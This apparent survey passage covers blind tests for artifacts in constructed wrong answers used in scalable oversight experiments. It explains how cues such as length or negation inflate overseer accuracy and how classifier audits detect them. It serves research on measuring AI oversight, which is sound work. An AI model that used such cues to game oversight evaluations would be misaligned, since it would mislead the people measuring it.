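# Blind tests for constructed wrong answers in AI oversight experiments

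## Why oversight experiments use constructed wrong answers and how cues distort them

An oversight experiment measures how well a person or an AI model, called the overseer, can judge the work of another AI model. Researchers show the overseer a question with either one answer or a right and a wrong answer side by side, sometimes with help such as a written critique or a debate between two models, and count how often the overseer's verdict is correct. The experiment needs answers that are certainly wrong, so researchers often write wrong answers on purpose or have a model write them. These constructed wrong answers can carry traces of how they were made, such as extra length or odd phrasing, and an overseer who notices a trace can reject the answer without finding the error. The score then overstates the overseer's skill. In a blind test for such traces, a classifier, a language model or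 a person tries to pick out the constructed answers without the information needed to do the task itself.

The experiments belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops an experimental design based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The design is called sandwiching because the AI model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced expert grading with multiple-choice questions that already had an answer key. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone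 and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Four years later, researchers still rely on answer keys. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, and included a dataset only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate. Debate experiments also mostly use questions with settled answers, because without one it is hard to tell whether the overseer was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes this point about politically polarised topics.

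### Why researchers make the errors themselves

Much of the work that people would like to oversee has no single correct answer. For example, an AI agent can search the web and write a long report in many acceptable ways. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes taking a run of such an agent, checking that a given failure is absent at a given spot, and having a model edit that spot to introduce it, so that the failure label is true by construction. Peer review presents the same difficulty because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper to check a reviewer's comments against, so the test in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in clean papers. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to add flaws deliberately when comparing research plans. Two independently designed experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say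 which is sounder overall, whereas a plan and a copy with one added flaw differ only in that flaw.

Even where an answer key exists, models often make too few mistakes for these experiments. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. They let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, choose which answer to argue for, and it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. An experimenter who relied on natural errors, the mistakes a model makes while trying to be right, would have to discard most of the questions.

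Models make few errors on tasks that are easy to label. Harder tasks supply plenty of natural errors, but finding them takes a lot of expert time. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked each step of 200 proofs that leading models had written for olympiad-level problems. Of the 1,860 steps, 780 were wrong. The marking took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per proof. Even this much work does not always produce reliable labels. For one medical dataset in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians reached the answer in the official key, so the researchers flagged all 97 as unreliable.

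Constructed errors are also useful because the researcher knows where they are. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether 50 participants could identify the faulty step in a model's reasoning, using 42 versions of correct reasoning edited to contain exactly one error each. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) records the location, original and altered text, error type, severity, description and correct answer for each of 150 planted errors. These details let a researcher check whether an overseer who rejected an answer did so for the right reason. Recchia and colleagues complain that most oversight studies examine only the verdict, and so cannot distinguish an overseer who is good at finding errors from one who uses a rule of thumb that happens to work.

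### One construction procedure, step by step

The benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues needed a plausible wrong answer for each of 100 GSM8K problems. Stronger models would argue for the right or the wrong answer, and a weaker one, GPT-4o mini, would serve as overseer. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each problem with its correct solution and a long prompt that takes the model through four stages:

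1. Brainstorm errors that an AI could plausibly make on this problem.
2. Write out at least three wrong solutions in full, and more if one type of error looks promising.
3. Assess each draft for plausibility.
4. Report the best one, edited.

Most of the prompt is advice on these stages. It rules out arithmetic slips because the arguing models have calculators, so the errors should be conceptual, either a wrong technique or a misreading of the problem. It suggests two misreadings, which are swapping "more" and "less", especially where this reverses the order of events, and subtracting the wrong number from the wrong number. It also recommends answers that use all the numbers in the problem and rules out absurd results such as a negative height, but notes that an answer much larger than the correct one need not arouse suspicion.

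In an invented example, Mia read 12 pages on Monday, 4 more than on Sunday, and the problem asks how many she read in all. She read 8 on Sunday, so the correct answer is 20. The recommended flip adds 4 instead of subtracting it, which gives 16 pages on Sunday and 28 in all. This is a good wrong answer because it uses both numbers, its arithmetic is correct, and a hurried reader might make the same mistake.

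If Claude follows the same advice on many problems, the wrong solutions may have patterns in common. Many would contain a reversed comparison, few would contain an arithmetic slip, and perhaps the wrong total would more often be the larger of the two. An overseer who has seen a few dozen pairs, or a model trained on them, could learn to reject the larger number, or any solution with a line like "so on Sunday she read 4 more". The overseer's job is to find the error by checking the solution against the problem. An overseer who instead distrusts reversed comparisons on sight has learned a habit of the error's author, and will go wrong on the next problem where the reversal is correct. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues asked Claude for a very diverse range of errors, and counting the error types across the 100 answers would go a long way toward showing whether it produced one.

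The prompt covers the more obvious giveaways. It tells Claude to look for anything that makes its draft differ in style from the correct solution, such as extra information in brackets, and to delete any remark that names the mistake. Claude must also not skip the faulty step, because a sharp overseer might take the gap as a sign of an error. The final version has to match the layout of the correct solution, opening and closing with the numerical answer. These precautions are sensible, but Claude checks its own drafts and may well miss its own mannerisms.

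Other construction methods have similar problems. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, uses a stricter prompt because models asked to insert an error in early trials sometimes produced a superficial or stylistic one. For a set of hard science questions, Recchia and colleagues gave model-written flawed solutions to subject experts, most with doctorates, and asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. The experts changed 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 as they stood. Ebadian and colleagues instead edit as little as possible. Their median alteration changes 2% of the text, and a separate check rejects pairs with unnatural prose or other telltale signs. Small edits limit differences in length and style, though the altered sentence may read awkwardly beside the sentences around it.

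### How a cue inflates overseer accuracy

In a hypothetical experiment, each of ten pairs of answers contains one right answer and one constructed wrong answer. The wrong answer is always longer because its writer added a sentence or two to make the error believable. An overseer who always picks the shorter answer would score ten out of ten without even reading the questions.

Overseer accuracy is the share of answers, or of pairs, that the overseer judges correctly, and here it is 100%. The length of the answers is a cue: a feature that marks an answer as constructed or wrong but is no part of what makes it wrong. (A wrong answer trimmed to the length of the right one would be exactly as wrong.) Inflation is the gap between the accuracy that the experimenter measured and the accuracy that the same overseer would have if the same errors carried no cues:

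inflation = measured accuracy − accuracy on the same errors without cues

If the experimenter trims the wrong answers until length no longer shows which answer is wrong, the overseer who went by length can only guess, and will get about five of the ten pairs right. Two other overseers can each find the real error in six of the pairs. On the remaining four, one falls back on length and the other guesses at random.

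| Overseer | Accuracy with the length cue | Expected accuracy without it | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the shorter answer | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Finds six errors, otherwise picks the shorter answer | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| Finds six errors, otherwise guesses | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The cue is the same in all three rows, and the inflation depends on how the overseer uses it. The cue also distorts the ranking, because the overseer who understands nothing now beats the one who finds six errors and guesses at the rest without using the cue. An experiment on whether debate helps overseers would also fail if unaided overseers already scored 100% by choosing the shorter answer, because debate could not raise their scores, however useful it was.

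Cues in constructed wrong answers can also distort metrics other than overseer accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue against judging oversight methods by accuracy and propose the agent score difference, the extra reward a model gets for arguing for the truth instead of a falsehood. In its simplest form it is log *p*₁ − log *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the probability that the overseer gives the true answer after hearing a model defend it, and *p*₂ is the probability that the overseer gives the false answer after hearing a model defend that one. If *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₂ is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. If a cue in the false answer made the overseer distrust it and lowered *p*₂ to 0.3, the difference would rise to 0.98, making honesty appear far more rewarding than it is.

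Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a case close to the invented one in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*. They were building an AI system to find weak points in studies of climate policy, and tested it on a short made-up study into which they planted one flaw at a time. Their first method added a sentence that named the flaw, and the detector searched for those same phrases. It found every flaw and located each one correctly, because the phrase also marked the flaw's location, so requiring the overseer to point to the error would not have prevented the problem. They then planted the flaws by deleting the supporting evidence or by rewriting a section in ordinary prose without the phrases. A keyword detector now found 2 of the 11 flaws, and their language-model system found 8. The drop from 11 to 2 is too rough to measure how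 much the phrases inflated the score, because the flaws themselves changed along with the wording, but it leaves little doubt that the perfect score came from the phrases.

Researchers have three kinds of check for cues. The first uses classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort items by label. If a classifier can pick out the errors from surface features alone, the items contain a cue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the task is to find the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. A classifier based on word counts scored 65.7% on planted failures, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on natural failures, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. However, the planted failures also came largely from a different type of task.

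In human trials, people try to tell constructed answers from genuine ones without doing the task, or rate how natural the answers sound. Raters for *Beyond Imitation* (2026) read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers. They judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the surrounding sentences, but that only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

The remaining check is whether overseers catch constructed errors as often as natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers of hardware designs missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. The gap could come from cues or from planted bugs being easier to see. Many benchmarks still lack such a comparison. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which uses 100 planted errors and has no such comparison, lists as its most important limitation that nobody knows how well its results carry over to errors in real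 papers.

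## What a blind test withholds and what its score means

A blind test has five parts: a set of items, the part of each item that the experimenter withholds, a guesser, the label that the guesser must predict, and a chance level to compare the score with. In the simplest case, each item is a question with one right answer and one constructed wrong answer in random order. The experimenter hides the question, and the guesser says which answer is wrong. Write *r(x)* for what remains of item *x* once the experimenter has withheld a part, *g* for the guesser and *y* for the item's true label. Over *N* items,

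blind accuracy = (number of items for which *g(r(x))* = *y*) ÷ *N*

The choice of guesser can change this number greatly. The older method is to train a partial-input classifier, a model that sees only part of each item. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps: choose the part to keep, cut every training and test item down to that part, train a model from scratch on the training items, and score it on the test items. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, skipped the training and prompted language models with the answer options and a few solved examples.

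Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared prompting and training using one small model, Qwen3-4B, on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question. With the questions hidden, the model picked the right option 23% of the time when only prompted and 41% after training on other items from the same set. Training lets a model learn the habits of whoever wrote the set, while a prompted model can rely on little beyond what wrong answers generally look like.

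A blind test that hides the question also hides any cue that appears only when the question and answer are seen together. Feng and colleagues built a dataset with such a cue from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence. For example, if the first sentence contained A, then B in the second meant "implies", F meant "contradicts", and D meant "neither". Since every code word occurs with all three labels, the codes don't help a classifier given only one sentence, but they reveal every label to a classifier given both. An oversight experiment could easily contain a similar cue. If constructed wrong answers repeat more of the question's wording than right answers do, the overseer can notice this but the blind guesser can't.

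The chance level is the accuracy of a guesser who ignores the content of the answers. If the experimenter shuffles the answers, it is 50% for a pair and 25% for four options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges, in which the right answer is option A 28.9% of the time. Always answering A therefore scores above 25%, and some language models choose the same position almost every time.

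Other scoring rules need their own calculation of the score expected from guessing. Ebadian and colleagues have overseers choose between a sound research plan and a copy with one added flaw. They show each pair in both orders and give full credit only if both choices are correct. A guesser who picks the first plan with probability *p* is right with probability *p* in one order and 1 − *p* in the other, so the probability of being right in both is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. A guesser who always picks the first plan scores zero.

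### Which answer is wrong, and which is constructed

The overseer has to say which answer is wrong, while someone checking the set for cues wants to know whether a guesser can tell which answer somebody made wrong on purpose. Which answer is wrong and which was made wrong on purpose are different questions, but they have the same answer for every item if every right answer in the set is genuine and every wrong one is constructed.

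Ebadian and colleagues use both labels. Their overseers judge which plan is sounder, while their check for telltale signs concerns which one is altered. The same feature can make a plan look sounder and also suggest that it was altered. The overseer models sometimes preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific. One of them identified a leak of supervision into the experiment in the altered plan, but favored the plan's disclosure of the leak because the original left the procedure unspecified. A guesser who knew that somebody had edited one of the plans might correctly take the same extra detail as a sign of the edit.

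In other sets, a guesser who can tell which answers were constructed can tell which are wrong with almost no further work. HellaSwag, an older test of common sense, asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage. People wrote the right continuations and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a guesser who recognises machine prose can do well without common sense. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested three benchmarks and found the highest blind accuracy on HellaSwag, 58.5% against a chance level of about 25%. They suspect that differences in style helped.

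To find out whether a guesser is detecting wrong answers or constructed ones, the experimenter needs items on which the two labels differ. Natural errors are wrong but not constructed. A right answer that a model has rewritten in the same way as the wrong ones differs from them only in being right, so traces of rewriting no longer help the guesser. Ebadian and colleagues come close to the second kind, because a model also writes their "original" plans, from facts it extracted from a published paper. Machine prose therefore doesn't reveal which plan in a pair is flawed, although only the flawed plan has gone through a further step, in which the flaw was inserted.

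### Cues, implausible answers and easy errors

An overseer can reject an answer quickly for reasons that have nothing to do with cues. In the invented problem about Mia, who read 12 pages on Monday and 20 in all, suppose that the overseer sees only final answers, and consider three wrong ones:

- "−4 pages". Nobody reads a negative number of pages, so anyone can reject this with the question hidden. Its plausibility is low.
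- "11 pages". With the question hidden, 11 looks as good as 20. Anyone who reads the question sees that Mia read more than that on Monday alone, so the error is easy to find by doing the task. Its difficulty is low.
- "28 pages in total", in a set where the right answers never include the words "in total". The extra words are a cue.

Deleting "in total" from the third answer removes the cue and leaves the answer just as wrong. The same kind of edit can't fix "−4 pages", because the negative number makes it both implausible and wrong. Both of these answers raise blind accuracy and "11 pages" does not, so an experimenter can't tell from a high blind score alone whether the wrong answers contain cues or are just implausible.

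Ebadian and colleagues deal with these problems at separate stages. Besides checking for telltale signs, they check that a reader can find the flaw from the research context and the altered plan, without consulting the source paper. Later they drop items that a panel of models solves in both orders. They describe this step as a filter for difficulty, not validity, though it would presumably also remove some items that the models solved through a cue.

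*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, makes a similar distinction. It counts an implausible wrong option as a writing error, under one of 19 rules borrowed from educational testing, and checks for shortcuts separately. Fixing one problem can cause another. MMLU-Pro added model-written wrong options to an earlier test to make it harder, but the toolkit found that some of the new options were implausible and that some questions now had more than one correct answer.

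### Three routes to a score above chance

One example in *BenchMarker* has four options: a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. The hidden question is about recycling, and the answer is the soda can. A guesser can pick it because soda is the only drink on the list. A more thoughtful guesser might reason that the other three do not degrade, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the can on that basis. Both score a point, but only the second has done something close to the intended task.

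A guesser who cannot see the question can still choose an answer in three ways. The guesser can use a surface feature of a single answer, such as its length or a word like "always", or compare the answers and pick the odd one out. The third way is to use knowledge of the subject, either to work out the missing question or to reject an answer that is false whatever the question was. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found all three in the written reasoning of language models, but the score does not show which one a guesser used.

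Showing a model the options one at a time prevents it from comparing them. In 2024, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger hid the question and asked models to call each option true or false. To make the results comparable with a choice among four, they treated the model as guessing among the options it had called true. If it accepts two options and one of them is right, it scores ½. If it rejects the right option but accepts another, it scores 0, and if it rejects all four, it scores ¼. On ARC, a test of school science, and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the models did worse than when they saw all four options together, so at least part of their blind accuracy came from comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models did better with single options, perhaps because seeing four long continuations at once confused them.

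*BenchMarker* tries to separate the knowledge route from the other two. Three language models answer with the question hidden and then guess what the question was. The toolkit reports a shortcut if they choose the right option and their guess does not match the real question. This works well for the soda can but less well for a guesser who rejects three options because they are false. That guesser uses knowledge of the subject without working out the question, so the toolkit would probably count the success as a shortcut.

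### When the guesser can still do the task

Some statements are false whatever the question, such as "the Moon is larger than the Earth", so a reader who knows they are false can reject them without seeing it. Ovcharov gives a subtler example from the Ukrainian examination, in a question about what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The right option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions". One wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the language of the law. Another offers property rights over intellectual work, where the Civil Code grants only personal non-property rights. A reader who knows the code can rule out both without the question, and then has at least an even chance of choosing correctly between the remaining two. That reader has not used a cue, because the misquoted words are what make the options wrong.

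Whether this can happen depends on the format of the options. In LEXam, another collection of law questions, the four-option items offer answers such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. When the question is hidden, these options have no legal content to judge, and Ovcharov's blind test on them gave a chance-level score.

A proof with an invalid step raises the same problem in a stronger form. If *a* = *b*, multiplying both sides by *a* and subtracting *b*² gives *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*², which factorises to (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, or 2 = 1. The error is the cancellation, which divides by zero. A reader can find this error just as easily without knowing what the proof was meant to establish, so hiding the theorem withholds nothing the reader needs. A guesser who scores 90% on such proofs may simply be good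 at mathematics. To make the test blind, the experimenter would have to withhold the reasoning itself and give the guesser only, say, the length of each step.

Withholding the same information can make a test blind for one kind of error but not for another. Among the flaws that Ebadian and colleagues insert, a "measurement mismatch" means the metric does not fit the claim under test, so a reader who cannot see the claim will struggle to spot it. "Data leakage" means the method uses information it should not have, such as examples held out for the final test, and a reader can often see that from the plan alone. If an experimenter hid the research question from guessers and reported one blind accuracy for all the flaws, the number would mix blind guessing with ordinary error-finding. It is safer to ask, for each type of error, whether a competent person could still find it in what remains.

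The word "No" is harder to classify. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions, and its current version pairs one true answer with one false one. If a question asks whether people use only a tenth of their brains, the right answer is "No". Removing that word would change the answer's claim, so within this item it is part of what makes the answer right. Across the whole set, however, 25% of the true answers open with a negation and only 6% of the false ones do, according to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*. A guesser who knows nothing about brains can therefore do better than chance by choosing answers that open with a negation.

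Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Judging by the Cover* that a negative answer is often the apt reply to a misconception, but argue that a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much about which answer is right. This seems right for overseers as well. The fault lies in the choice of questions, not the wording of any one answer, and would shrink if the set included more misconceptions that deny something true, for which the right answer is "Yes". Namjoo and colleagues also had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length, and the true ones were bare assertions. A classifier trained on TruthfulQA using only such surface features picked the false answer every time. An overseer who relied on "No" would be misled in the same way on these pairs, so the regularity works as a cue in practice even though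 each "No" is appropriate to its question.

### Single answers, pairs and AUC

The same answers can give different blind scores depending on how the experimenter shows them. In this invented example, the wrong answer in each pair is always a little longer than the right one:

| Pair | Length of right answer | Length of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 words | 40 words |
| 2 | 50 words | 70 words |
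| 3 | 60 words | 80 words |
| 4 | 100 words | 120 words |

A guesser who sees the answers in pairs and rejects the longer one gets all 4 pairs right, or 100%. A guesser who sees the eight answers one at a time can't compare them, so must choose a length cutoff. Calling every answer over 65 words wrong misjudges the 40-word wrong answer and the 100-word right one, so the guesser gets 6 out of 8 right, or 75%. No other cutoff does better on these eight answers, and this one might well do worse on new answers because it was fitted to these.

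AUC (short for "area under the curve", after the graph usually used to compute it) doesn't need a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen item of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item of the other, with ties counting as half. In the example the score is length, and each of the four wrong answers is compared with all four right answers, not just the one it was paired with, which makes 16 comparisons. The 40-word wrong answer is longer than one right answer, the 70-word and 80-word ones are each longer than three, and the 120-word one is longer than all four. The total is 11, so the AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69. A useless score gives 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means that the score would work better if reversed.

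AUC is especially helpful when one class is much larger than the other. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a guesser who calls all of them right has an accuracy of 90% but an AUC of 0.5, because every answer gets the same score. Namjoo and colleagues prefer AUC for this reason. On two of the datasets they examined, their classifier's high accuracy was about what it would have got by always naming the more common class.

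Both measures can miss a cue that appears only within pairs. In the table above, length identifies every wrong answer for an overseer who sees pairs, but its AUC over single answers is only 0.69. The classifier that Namjoo and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA also judged single answers, and it reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715 on 1,580 of them. An overseer who compares the two answers in each pair might do better with the same features. A blind test meant to explain overseer accuracy should therefore show the guesser answers in the same arrangement that the overseer sees.

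Any one guesser's accuracy is also only a lower bound on how well the answers can be told apart, as Chandak and colleagues point out, because a better guesser might score higher. When the guesser sees one answer at a time and half of the answers are right, the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2. Here *d* is the total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the right and wrong answers differ as two populations. An accuracy of 68.9% implies a *d* of at least about 0.38. Part of that distance may come from content, since true and false statements differ in more than their style.

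### Two options or four

When a question has more than two options, a model that can't see the question can sometimes find the answer by looking for the odd one out, which is impossible with a pair. TruthfulQA originally offered one correct answer and usually four or five incorrect ones, some of which paraphrased each other. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the single correct answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) calculates that simple rules like this could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. TruthfulQA's creators responded with the current version, in which each question has one correct and one incorrect answer. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all the models it compared scored higher on the pairs than on the original version, and interprets this as evidence that they had not been exploiting the extra options. The evidence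 is weak, because guessing scores 50% on pairs and only about 22% on the older format.

Pairs did not remove the problem either. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 83% on the new version without seeing a question, and they remark that having only two options arguably makes guessing easier. The right answer has to look better than only one wrong answer in a pair, rather than three in a set of four. Suppose a cue makes the right answer look better than a random wrong one 80% of the time. If the three wrong answers vary independently of each other, a guesser who picks the best-looking of four options will be right between 51% (0.8 cubed) and 80% of the time. The same cue could therefore produce a blind accuracy of 80% on pairs and 51% on four options.

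Raw scores from different formats are therefore hard to compare. One rough conversion assumes that the guesser knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest at the chance level *c*. Accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives *k* = (accuracy − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Applied to three of the results from Chandak and colleagues:

| Test | Options | Blind accuracy | Chance level | Share "known" (*k*) |
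|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, new version | 2 | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 10% | 34% |

The classifier's raw accuracy is similar on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but by this measure it gets nearly twice as much from the options of MMLU-Pro, most of which a language model wrote. The conversion assumes a guesser either knows the answer or has no information about it, so a guesser who rules out seven of ten options and picks among the other three will seem to know some answers outright.

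## Classifiers that see only surface features of the answer

The guesser that needs the least compute for a blind test is a small classifier that uses a few counts, such as how many words an answer has and how many of them are "no" or "not". It is also easy to inspect because its weights show which features it relies on, whereas the researcher has to work out how a language model guesses well.

### Origins in natural language inference

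The method became well known through natural language inference, the task that SNLI tests. To build SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one that must be true given the caption, one that might be, and one that can't be. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on these sentences without the captions. It chose the correct label out of three 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

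To contradict a caption, the workers habitually wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they changed "dog" to "animal" and left out details, so these sentences tended to be short. Some of this probably came from the instructions, whose one worked example used both "animals" and "outdoors". Both words became signs of the same label in the finished dataset. A prompt that recommends swapping "more" and "less" could likewise make those words signs of a model's wrong answers.

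In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their classifier saw only half of each item, but on six of the datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model that saw both halves was 80.6%. The largest gains over guessing the most common label came on the two datasets whose sentences people had written to fit a given label, which is also how researchers obtain constructed wrong answers.

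Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers also succeed on sentences written by models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on the human-written sentences in SNLI, so different models may produce similar patterns. An experimenter who uses several models to write wrong answers may therefore get less variety than expected.

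### TruthfulQA: the critique and the reply

In January 2025 Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja published a critique of TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version. They applied two rules that don't require reading the question to 256 of its 817 questions. The first is to cross out any option that implies another, and the second is to pick the odd one out. For example, one question is what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Five of the six options describe some kind of harm, and the correct one is that nothing happens.

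Turner and Kurzeja calculated their theoretical score of 79.6% by labelling by hand how far each rule narrowed the options, then assuming a guess from the smaller set. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules itself with the questions hidden, it scored 66.6%, still three times the chance level. Turner later warned that 79.6% might be slightly too high because Alex Cloud had pointed out a logical flaw in the original form of the first rule.

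TruthfulQA's two-option version, made in reply to the critique, uses wrong answers chosen by hand to express the misconception that each question targets. Its creators also tried to keep each wrong answer similar to the right one in format and length. The lengths are close, averaging 9.4 words for right answers and 8.6 for wrong ones. But negation is unbalanced, with an average of 0.52 negation words in right answers and 0.15 in wrong ones.

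### The procedure, step by step

Namjoo and colleagues found this imbalance in September 2026 with a procedure that would work on any set of paired answers:

1. Choose features that can't encode whether an answer is correct. They used six: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, how much of it consists of hedges such as "probably", its word count, the average length of its words, and the share of its words that are distinct.
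2. Divide the pairs into five groups, or folds, keeping both answers of a pair together. The classifier trains on four folds and predicts the fifth, and the folds take turns until every answer has a prediction.
3. Fit a simple classifier. They put all the features on a common scale and used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results.
4. Report the AUC with an interval. To get one, redraw whole pairs at random many times and see how much the AUC varies.
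5. Remove features, singly and in groups, and repeat the test to see which ones carry the signal.

The second step matters because the answers to a question share much of their wording. A flexible classifier trained on one answer could memorize that wording and give the other answer the same label. If each question has one correct and one wrong answer, that label is always wrong, so the score could be too low and a cue could go undetected. If each question has several wrong answers, reusing the label could make the score too high.

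The six features gave an AUC of 0.715 on the two-option TruthfulQA, with a 95% interval of 0.688 to 0.738. Namjoo and colleagues reran the test 10,000 times with the labels randomly swapped within pairs. The average AUC was 0.497, and no rerun reached 0.715.

The last step shows where the signal comes from:

| Features removed | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.715 | 68.9% |
| Opening negation | 0.714 | 68.9% |
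| Number of negation words | 0.641 | 62.5% |
| Both negation features | 0.592 | 58.2% |
| Hedging | 0.707 | 68.0% |
| Word count, word length and share of distinct words | 0.674 | 68.5% |

Removing the opening-negation feature alone barely changes the AUC, because the negation-word count already includes an opening "No". Removing only one feature at a time would therefore make opening negations look harmless. Removing both negation features lowers the AUC much more, though it stays above chance.

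Namjoo and colleagues traced the signal to single words. "No" appears in 195 of the right answers and 49 of the wrong ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 right answers and no wrong ones, so an overseer could accept every answer containing it without making a mistake on this set. Many of these answers probably resemble the one about the lake, where the question describes something harmless and the misconception is that it has an effect.

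The first step of the procedure is harder than it looks, because whether a feature can encode correctness depends on the questions as well as the feature. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "No" is often a fitting reply to a misconception. In a set containing only false beliefs phrased as yes-or-no questions, the correct answer would always begin with "No".

### The same six features on other datasets

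Namjoo and colleagues ran the same test on 13 other datasets. The results range from almost perfect separation to none:

| Dataset | Task | Texts tested | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spot made-up answers | 20,000 | 0.973 | 0.970–0.975 |
| MedHallu | Spot made-up medical findings | 20,000 | 0.821 | 0.816–0.826 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Reject misconceptions | 1,580 | 0.715 | 0.688–0.738 |
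| MultiNLI | Natural language inference | 6,692 | 0.641 | 0.628–0.655 |
| FEVER | Check factual claims | 13,332 | 0.578 | 0.568–0.587 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 3,676 | 0.509 | 0.501–0.515 |
| RTE | Natural language inference | 277 | 0.500 | 0.435–0.571 |

RTE shows why the interval is necessary. Its AUC is exactly at chance, but with only 277 texts the interval extends to 0.571, close to the AUC of FEVER, where the signal is clear. Many oversight experiments have no more items than this, so a blind score near chance may mean only that the test was too small to detect a signal.

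The two highest scores belong to sets of constructed wrong answers written by language models. For *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote false answers in two ways, and a filter then kept the more difficult one. This filtering did not remove the length cue. The false answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3, and when Namjoo and colleagues removed the length-related features, the AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.544. (*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) documents that length can also mark the mistakes that models make unprompted.) MedHallu has more than one cue, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710 and all six features together give 0.821.

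Turner and Kurzeja had also noticed the length difference in HaluEval QA. They calculated that calling every answer of more than 27 characters false would be right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5, which saw the question and some relevant background knowledge, was right only 62.6% of the time, so it can't have used length much. *Auditing Failure Attribution* states more generally that a classifier's success on part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not whether models use it.

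Cues also carry over when researchers reuse data. HaluBench, a later benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items unchanged from HaluEval QA. On those items, a classifier using the six features has an AUC of 0.971.

### Audit-Prune: removing the pairs that carry the cue

The simplest way to remove a cue is to drop the pairs that show it most clearly, but this can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if you delete every contradiction containing "no" from SNLI, the word still appears in the other two classes and so becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction.

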